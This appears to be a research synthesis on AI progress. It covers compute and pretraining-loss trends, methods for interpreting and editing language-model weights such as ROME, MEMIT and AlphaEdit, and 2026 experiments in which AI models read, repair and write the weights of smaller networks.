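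Small experiments can be extremely cheap. Patel and Han's largest runs used $10^{19}$ operations each, about seven GPU-hours or $20 at the rates above. They also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by testing them this way. But Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. In that case, results from small experiments would mislead someone planning an expensive run.

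A small test can also miss most of the gain a design would bring at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

Such algorithms also distort estimates of past progress. Suppose a company's 2026 model used $3\times10^{25}$ operations and its 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match it. The new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient, which is the relevant figure if computing power stops growing. Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, but only their unpublished data could confirm this.

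Attributing more research output to computing power can reverse the forecast. Chan and colleagues use a quantity $r$, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). But if computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output, as in one calculation by Ho and Whitfill, labour accounts for only a third. Dividing the range by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, which means progress would fade.

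*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The paper measures models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself with no growth in human labour or training compute, each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, and they think the figure has been rising. Some models leave out limits on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, considers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, and expressly leaves training and experimental compute to later research.

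### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Training a model to a given level of performance is getting cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 takes 1/700 of the time it took in 2019, which means that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. It is harder to tell whether progress at the frontier is also getting cheaper, because companies seldom publish how good their unfinished models are.

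In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

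OpenAI measures loss on its own code. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, its staff explain that they know this code is not publicly available, so a model can't do well by having memorised it.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the probability its models assigned to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The size of the speed-up depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

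If OpenAI had spent the same amount on pretraining each year, each unit of progress would have become about seven times cheaper. But METR's graph plots loss against release date, not computation, so it doesn't show how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that the jump occurred because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model released around March 2026 then combined two years of human research with computing power that was already available. If so, part of the acceleration was a one-time catch-up.

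The long flat stretch before 2026 fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts this. Anthropic published its own curve in December. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies test on different texts, so nobody can compare their losses directly.

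Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so OpenAI made large improvements for several years with little progress in pretraining.

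## Laboratory studies of how well people can read and edit weights

A direct edit avoids most of the computation that training requires, but the editor has to know which weights to change and how. This has proved hard both for interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the numbers in a trained network do, and for model-editing researchers, who try to change one fact in a network without disturbing the rest.

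### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

In the six-weight network, doubling the first row of $W_1$, from (1, −1) to (2, −2), and halving the first weight of $W_2$, from 2 to 1, leaves the output the same for every input. The first hidden number is twice as large but is multiplied by half as much. That weight of $W_2$ could have any positive value if the first row of $W_1$ were rescaled to match, so the number 2 means nothing without the weights around it.

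Superposition makes things worse. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance that a text is in French. If each feature had its own place in the hidden state, a researcher could simply watch that number. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to fit in extra features by giving them overlapping directions. Three features fit into two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Each column of $W$ below is the direction of one feature:

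$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network reads a feature back by multiplying the hidden state by that feature's column of $W$. The entries of $W^{\top}W$, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix, give the effect of each feature on each reading. Raising one feature by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and lowers the other two by 0.5. This does no harm if only one feature is present, because the network replaces negative readings with zero. If two features are present, both readings are 0.5 instead of 1.

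The arrangement therefore suits features that are rarely present. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, then when one is present, there is only about a 2% chance that at least one of the other two is too, so the network can represent a third feature with little downside. If each appeared in half of all inputs, that chance would be 75%. A network may also let some features overlap and drop the others, a regime that *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes in a version of the toy model where every feature matters equally.

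An editor can't easily change one of these features alone. The first hidden number is the first feature minus half of each of the others, so any weight that multiplies it acts on all three. A rank-one edit that erases the first feature's direction also cuts the readings of the other two from 1 to 0.75.

The size of real models is an obstacle too. Written out as text, a weight such as −0.01373 takes perhaps five tokens, so 27 billion weights would take 135 billion tokens, enough to fill 135,000 context windows of a million tokens each. A single matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns would fill 125. A person who looked at one weight per second without a break would need about 856 years to see them all. A program can compute summaries of a matrix instead, but someone still has to decide which summaries to compute.

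### What interpretability can recover

Most interpretability research studies hidden states instead of weights. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The dictionaries held up to 34 million directions and accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the hidden states of one middle layer.

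Circuit tracing goes further by following how features in one layer affect features in later ones. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the result. That understanding covered only one prompt, while changing a weight can affect the network's response to every prompt.

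Circuit tracing explains a substitute for the network, built from simpler functions that imitate its layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out that such an explanation is hard to relate to the actual weights, and so hard to use for planning a precise edit. They instead break up the weights themselves, writing each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices.

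The weights can be divided in endlessly many ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing a good division. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, lists three: the pieces should add up to the original weights, each input should need as few pieces as possible, and each piece should be simple. Bushnaq and colleagues added a tougher check. For each input, their software searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces that the input supposedly doesn't need, and training adjusts the pieces until even that removal does little harm.

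The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 1/400 the size of the 27-billion-weight Qwen model. They found, for example, pieces of an attention layer that together detect the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the model changed as they intended. Of these studies, this one came closest to editing weights the way a programmer edits code, but the researchers present it only as a proof of concept.

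Another approach is to train networks that are easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. Deleting these circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the right parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

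A developer who wanted a model to edit itself could train it this way. That wouldn't help with existing models, although the 2025 paper describes "bridges", trained maps that convert a dense model's hidden states into a sparse model's and back.

### Whether models can describe their own workings

A model could conceivably know things about its own workings that researchers don't. In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a model that they might add the vector for a concept to its hidden states, then did so during a forward pass and asked whether it noticed anything. When they injected the concept of "all caps", Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it. The model succeeded on only about a fifth of trials, even with well-chosen settings.

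The prompt printed in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, tells the model that half of the trials are controls with no injection. A model that always reported an injection would be right half the time. Correctly naming the injected concept is much stronger evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess the right word from so many. The models' further descriptions are less trustworthy. Opus 4.1 called the injected thought "overly intense", which the 2026 paper says may be an embellishment suggested by the prompt.

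The results also concern hidden states, which later layers receive as input. Layers use the weights to calculate but never receive them as input. A model that detects "all caps" has not identified any of the weights that produce or respond to that concept. To examine its weights, it would have to open the weight file with software, as an outsider would. GPT-6 Astra has done this with small networks.

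### Changing one fact by formula

Researchers who edit models usually attempt a much smaller task, such as making a network place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

Meng and colleagues first used a procedure called causal tracing to look for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from giving the right answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one hidden state from the normal run, to see how much this raised the probability of the right answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by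 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs contributed much more than attention at this token, so the researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject.

ROME treats the second matrix of such an MLP, $W$, as a memory. The matrix receives a vector $k$, the key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector $v$, the value, which holds information about it. The edit $\Delta$ must make the new key $k_*$ return the new value $v_*$ while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If those keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the problem is

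$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert \Delta K\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta k_*=v_*-Wk_*$$

Let $C=KK^{\top}$, which records how strongly the other keys use each direction. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, gives $\Delta C=\Lambda k_*^{\top}$ for some column vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying on the right by $C^{-1}$ gives $\Delta=\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$, a rank-one edit. The constraint then determines $\Lambda$, and the edited matrix is

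$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The second layer of the six-weight network shows what $C$ does. Suppose the edit should make the input (2, 1), whose key is (1, 2), produce 4 instead of its current 3. Suppose also that a sample of other inputs gives the key (0, 2.5) four times and (1, 0) once. The formula changes $W_2$ from (2, 0.5) to about (2.86, 0.57), and the unrounded weights produce exactly 4. The output for the input (1, 2), whose key is (0, 2.5), rises from 1.25 to 1.42. It would rise to 2.25 if the formula ignored the other keys by setting $C$ to the identity matrix.

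In a real model, ROME estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text. It finds $v_*$ by gradient descent, adjusting the value vector until the model gives the new answer. The method therefore needs gradients to work out what the matrix should return, but not to compute the weight change itself.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine." After an edit, GPT-2 XL assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more likely than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. But ROME edits only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle doesn't teach it that the iconic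 landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle.

MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. It replaces the strict constraint with a compromise between new and old facts:

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts, $K_0$ holds the keys of the facts to preserve, and $R$ holds the changes in the matrix's output that the new facts require.

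Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to protect the old facts completely. They multiply the edit by a matrix $P$ that removes every direction the preserved keys use, so that

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

If (0, 2.5) is the only key to preserve in the six-weight network, the edit can change only the first weight of $W_2$, as did the harmless edit described earlier, which raised that weight from 2 to 3. But if the key (1, 0) must also be preserved, the two keys span every direction, so no edit is possible.

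Large models have nearly the same problem. Fang and colleagues estimate the preserved keys from 100,000 facts. Those keys use almost every direction at least a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the keys use it very little. According to *BetaEdit* (2026), this approximation lets edits leak into the preserved facts. The leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

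AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT in Fang and colleagues' own test, which made 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. After the edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. The score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

### Finding a fact and changing it

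Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps people change it, as ROME seemed to show. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already produce correctly. For each fact, they compared the causal-tracing result at each layer with how well a ROME edit worked there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

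ROME worked well in nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. One possible reason is that each layer adds to the same hidden state, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact stored in another. Whatever the reason, an editor may succeed without understanding how the network stored the original fact, so a successful edit doesn't show that the editor had that understanding.

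### What an edited model gets wrong

A person who learns that the Space Needle is in Paris will also conclude that it is in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested edited models on RippleEdits, a benchmark of implied facts, and found that they often fail to draw such conclusions. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the editing methods. Later methods have not solved the problem. In a test of 100 edits in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit scored 21% on logical implications and MEMIT scored 19%. Both methods, and the new one that the paper proposes, scored zero on one of the two tests that combine the new fact with another.

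Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspect that the edits only link a name to a word. They edited models to give, for example, English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then had them complete the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact facts, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. An edited Qwen2.5 model completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer, but when asked whether the new statements were true, it said that only 37.3% were.

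Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine methods they tested collapse on all four of their datasets. On one dataset, the Llama model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary prompts and only 6.2% of negated ones, where that answer is wrong. Unedited language models can also handle negation badly, so editing may not have caused some of the failures. The true-or-false results are harder to explain this way, because that test involves no negation.

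Edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited fact. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single ROME edit sometimes broke an entire model, usually when the subject was one common word at the start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced this partly to a flaw in ROME's published code, which computed keys in two inconsistent ways, and offered a simple fix.

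Damage from long series of edits has been harder to prevent. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits accumulated, models lost earlier edits and other facts, slowly at first and then abruptly. Models edited with MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed Fang and colleagues' main results at 2,000 edits and then made more edits. The table gives the percentage of edited CounterFact facts for which each model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

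| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The score compares only two answers, so the results at 5,000 edits are close to chance. Suresh and Hariharan can't explain GPT-J's recovery and say it may be an artefact of their evaluation. General abilities declined more gradually, but the 8-billion-weight Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, probably because its formula assumes a different layer structure.

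Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation for this kind of damage. Hidden states vary enormously in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k$ measures the variation in direction $k$ over $n$ inputs, and an edit moves the hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative disturbance is

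$$R_k=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 30 of a Llama 3.1 model, $\sigma_k$ was about 4,900 in the strongest direction and 0.00004 in the weakest. Relative to normal variation, the same small movement is therefore more than 100 million times larger in the weakest direction. The disturbance may not matter, because a direction that carries almost no signal may have little effect on the output. But Ren and colleagues also found that a simple system that looks up new facts in an external store and adds them to the prompt did better than every method that changed weights, in all the conditions they tested.

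Some of the damage doesn't show up on standard tests. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) studied what a model does when a retrieved document contradicts what it has learned. After a thousand edits, the model was as accurate on multiple-choice questions as before but much worse at judging which documents to believe, even about unedited facts. *CRANE* (2026) found that some edits to models that reason about images destroyed the format of their written reasoning.

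### Lenient tests, and the replies

Many of the high scores for model editing came from tests that gave the model a lot of help. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that models had got wrong. Under realistic conditions, the edited models answered 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier papers.

Part of the difference came from teacher forcing, in which the tests supply the correct earlier tokens as the model answers. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the tests fill in "Horacio" before asking for "Coppola", even if the model would have begun with another name. The tests also cut off each answer at the length of the correct one, so an edited model that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name would get full marks. When Yang and colleagues let a Llama 3 model edited with ROME stop on its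 own, its score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%.

The 38.5% average makes formula-based editing look somewhat worse than it was, because it includes two methods, GRACE and WISE, that add new parts to a model instead of changing its existing weights. These scored 1.2% and 21.6%, while ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. But after 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT both had success rates of 0.2% or less. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, but still scored below 30%.

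Some researchers have since adopted the stricter standard. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses freely generated answers as one of its main measures. Others have tried to show that better methods can meet it. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues, several of whom worked on the *Mirage* study, did this with ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier editing studies had trained on one fact until the model learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly instead raised one method's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7%. With further changes, the approach handled 100,000 edits without a loss of general abilities, and it worked on a model with 72 billion weights.

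They also fine-tuned 160 different parts of a Llama 3 model separately, and nearly all of them could learn the new facts. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that a fact can be put in many places. But gradients set the weights in these experiments, so the results are stronger evidence that training works than that direct editing does.

*UltraEdit* (2025) is a stronger reply in defense of direct editing. Its method needs no additional training, and it reports stable performance over as many as 2 million edits. However, it acknowledges that cost prevented a fuller evaluation of models after that many edits. Because results in the *Mirage* study depended so much on the test, the most important question, how well models work after that many edits, remains open.

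### What this means for a model that edits weights

Some of the difficulties people face wouldn't slow a model down much. Tracing one prompt may take a person several hours, but a model able to do the same work could trace thousands in parallel. It also wouldn't get bored, and it could write programs to search the weights.

Superposition would remain, because it is a property of the network, not the reader. But Hase and colleagues' results suggest that a model might not need to understand the weights to make a narrow change. It could try many edits and keep those that pass its tests, so the quality of its tests would matter more than the quality of its explanations.

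Improving a general ability is a different problem from changing a fact. ROME uses the answer the edited model should give to find $v_*$, the vector that the matrix should return. Nobody can write down such a vector for "reason better about mathematics". A model could derive targets from many solved problems, but then it would be doing something close to training. It is easier to find and correct one fault that spoils many answers, as Astra did when it stopped a small model from repeating itself.

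A model that edited itself repeatedly would also have to cope with accumulated damage. In the experiments with facts, a method could perform very well after 2,000 edits and no better than chance after 5,000. Edits that improve an ability might accumulate damage faster or slower than edits to facts. A model that tested itself only on mathematics could also miss a decline elsewhere, such as in its judgement of which documents to trust.

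## Experiments in which one model edits another model's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave GPT-6 Astra eight tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing the weights of smaller networks. They call this weight-space programming. Simple rules such as Adam now optimise weights, but Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon do this by reasoning about the weights. They released all the prompts, replies and code, so others could check and extend the results within days.

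### The eight tasks

*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) sorts the experiments by what Astra had to work with. The table below combines that breakdown with results listed by Maier and by Kundu (2026), who repeated all eight tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method. A copying head is a part of an attention block that continues a repeated pattern by copying what came next the last time.

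| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | The weights as text | Right for 4 of 4 networks |
| 2. Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | The weights as text | Right for 3 of 3 networks |
| 3. Name a text model's training language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Python, without running the network | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in 3 of 3 models |
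| 4. Repair a controller whose car never clears a ramp | 172,000 | The weights as text and one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| 5. Write networks that play three games | 20,000 | The rules and source code of each game | Beat networks that PPO had trained for 100 million steps |
| 6. Write a network that plays Go on a small board | 1.5 million | Python and up to 50 batches of games | With 50 batches, beat a PPO network of the same size |
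| 7a. Pick the sycophantic one of two Gemma 3 models | 270 million | Python, without running the models | Failed in 4 of 4 attempts |
| 7b. The same task | 270 million | Python and the models' attention patterns | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |
| 8a. Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 0.8 billion | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| 8b. Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python and up to 50 batches of test runs | Score went from 6.8% to 7.7% at most |

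Honnibal objects that the study presents two techniques as one. Astra read raw numbers without tools only in tasks 1, 2 and 4, where the largest network had 172,000 weights. In every test on a real language model, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, as human engineers often do. The study contains no single technique that could both write a small network from nothing and improve a large one. Such a technique would suggest a deep grasp of weights.

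The first technique also can't be scaled up to a language model, because even a small one has far too many weights to fit into a context window as text. The results on tiny networks are therefore little evidence of whether Astra could improve a model like itself.

### Reading and writing small networks

The games in task 1 took place on a small grid, and the prompt labelled the network's inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, shows that these details reveal a lot about the game. He used three lines of Python to map how strongly the first layer responds to each square. For Breakout, the agent's weights form a line along the bottom of the board, where the paddle moves. The task also does not require a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model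 weights, too*, gave three of the same prompts to an open-weight model on his own computer. It identified all three games, taking 46 to 65 minutes for each.

Kundu made the task harder by training networks on the 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time on Pong and Freeway and never on Ms. Pac-Man. It could tell from the weights which bytes a network depended on, but it relied on its recall of published memory maps to interpret those bytes in Pong and Breakout.

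Claude tended to guess a likely answer when it could infer little from the weights. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts to name a text model's training language, although one of the three models had learned Python code and another romanised Japanese. It did recognise all ten untrained networks that Kundu included as controls.

Both models did well at finding copying heads, and these answers are easy to check by running the network. Claude's lists included the right head in all 15 attempts. Claude also identified the sycophantic Gemma model from weights alone in all six attempts, a task Astra had failed. But the test covered only three pairs of models, and Kundu had supplied their vocabulary and the table that turns tokens into vectors. With these, Claude could measure which model in each pair had the stronger tendency to copy answer labels such as "A" or "B", the habit Kundu had trained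 into the sycophantic models.

Writing a network is a different skill from editing a trained one. Maier points out that Astra first designed an ordinary algorithm, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translated it into weights. The resulting Breakout network scored 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a PPO network trained for 500 million steps. Maier would have liked to see the same algorithm run as ordinary code, which might have done just as well.

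Kundu's repairs show the same pattern. In one task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, but the trained policy only pushed right. Claude made one hidden unit compute $\tanh(1000v)$, which is close to 1 or −1 depending on the sign of the car's velocity $v$, and made the network push in the direction of travel. Success rose from 0% to at least 99.9% in all five attempts. To fix a spacecraft that hovered without landing, Claude disconnected the trained units and rebuilt from memory a hand-written controller that comes with the simulator. Claude had no equally good formula for Acrobot, a two-jointed pendulum. The best Acrobot network it wrote without feedback scored −172.8, while training with PPO reached −90.8 after only 100,000 steps.

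### How Astra stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping

Task 8a was the most important because its subject was a working language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In its thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, but it keeps rechecking itself in nearly the same words. In this mode, 93.0% of its answers to the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The model's developer warns about these loops. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's instructions also mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't explain how to fix it.

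Astra could run the model on practice problems and on texts of its own. It had 50 "forward passes" for this, each a batch that could contain hundreds of texts. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the session from the logs.

Astra began by writing four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair contained reasoning that made progress, and the other contained a looping version of the same reasoning. It ran the model on all eight and recorded the hidden states at one layer. If $m_{loop}$ is the average hidden state over the looping texts and $m_{prod}$ is the average over the productive ones, the direction in which looping moves the hidden state is

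$$u=\frac{m_{loop}-m_{prod}}{\lVert m_{loop}-m_{prod}\rVert}$$

Astra then needed to know which weights push the hidden state along $u$. The MLP in each layer ends with a matrix $W$ that has 3,584 columns. The MLP multiplies each column $w_j$ by an internal number $h_j$ and adds the sum to the hidden state, so column $j$ pushes along $u$ by $h_j\,(u^{\top}w_j)$. Astra changed the columns by the rule

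$$w_j\to w_j-\alpha\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u$$

This is the rank-one edit $W-\alpha uu^{\top}W$ from the six-weight example, except that an editor can apply it to only some of the columns. Suppose $u$ is (1, 0) and a column is (3, 4). With $\alpha=1$, the column becomes (0, 4) and has no component along $u$. With $\alpha=6$, it becomes (−15, 4), so its component along $u$ is five times as large as before and has the opposite sign.

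Astra tried several versions in layers 15 and 19, testing each on a fresh batch of practice problems.

| Edit | Practice problems correct |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha=1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha=2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha=3$ | 48% |
| A random direction in place of $u$ | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha=6$ | 55% |

The random-direction control showed that disturbing these layers was not enough to produce the improvement. For the final edit, Astra chose the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest along $u$ on looping text. Each column holds 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) compared the released files and confirmed that the edit reverses and amplifies the looping direction, although several accounts say that Astra removed it.

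Finding $u$ took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the value of $\alpha$ took about eight hours and 28 batches. Astra settled on the edit after about ten hours and used its last 17 batches to retest it. The session lasted 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting for a service outage to end, as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. The model's score also rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. In separate sessions with only 10 and 25 batches, Astra's edits left about 87% of answers hitting the limit, and the model scored 12.3% and 14.1% on MATH-500.

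TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* examines the edited columns token by token in four recorded loops and one control. The edit's effect was two to four times stronger inside a loop than in the rest of the same run. The edit also made the model less certain of continuing the loop, with 15.9% of the tokens in a loop having a probability below 90%, compared with 0.4% in the original model. The sample is small, but the results fit Astra's diagnosis.

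### Other ways to stop the loops

Besides the lack of repeat sessions, Maier criticised the lack of any comparison with cheaper ways of stopping loops. Other people soon supplied both.

The easiest remedy is to switch off thinking mode, which is Qwen's default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a rerun in which the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% with thinking off, depending on how answers are counted. In an independent replication, Jonathan Coletti found that the edit lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.2 points when thinking was off. Takehi and colleagues reply that they tested a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off does not repair the weights. That is true, and Astra did repair thinking mode, but someone who only wanted more correct answers could have got most of the improvement by turning it off.

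It isn't necessary to change the weights to get the edit's effect either. If $S$ is the set of edited columns, the MLP's output after the edit is

$$\sum_j h_jw_j-\alpha\Big(\sum_{j\in S}h_j\,u^{\top}w_j\Big)u$$

The first term is the original output, and the second is a multiple of the fixed vector $u$. Software could instead leave the weights unchanged and add the second term during each forward pass. Researchers call this activation steering, and Wang and colleagues argue that Astra's edit is a special case of it. Barry also found that a steering vector has the same effect. Editing the weights has the practical advantage that the model then runs on ordinary software.

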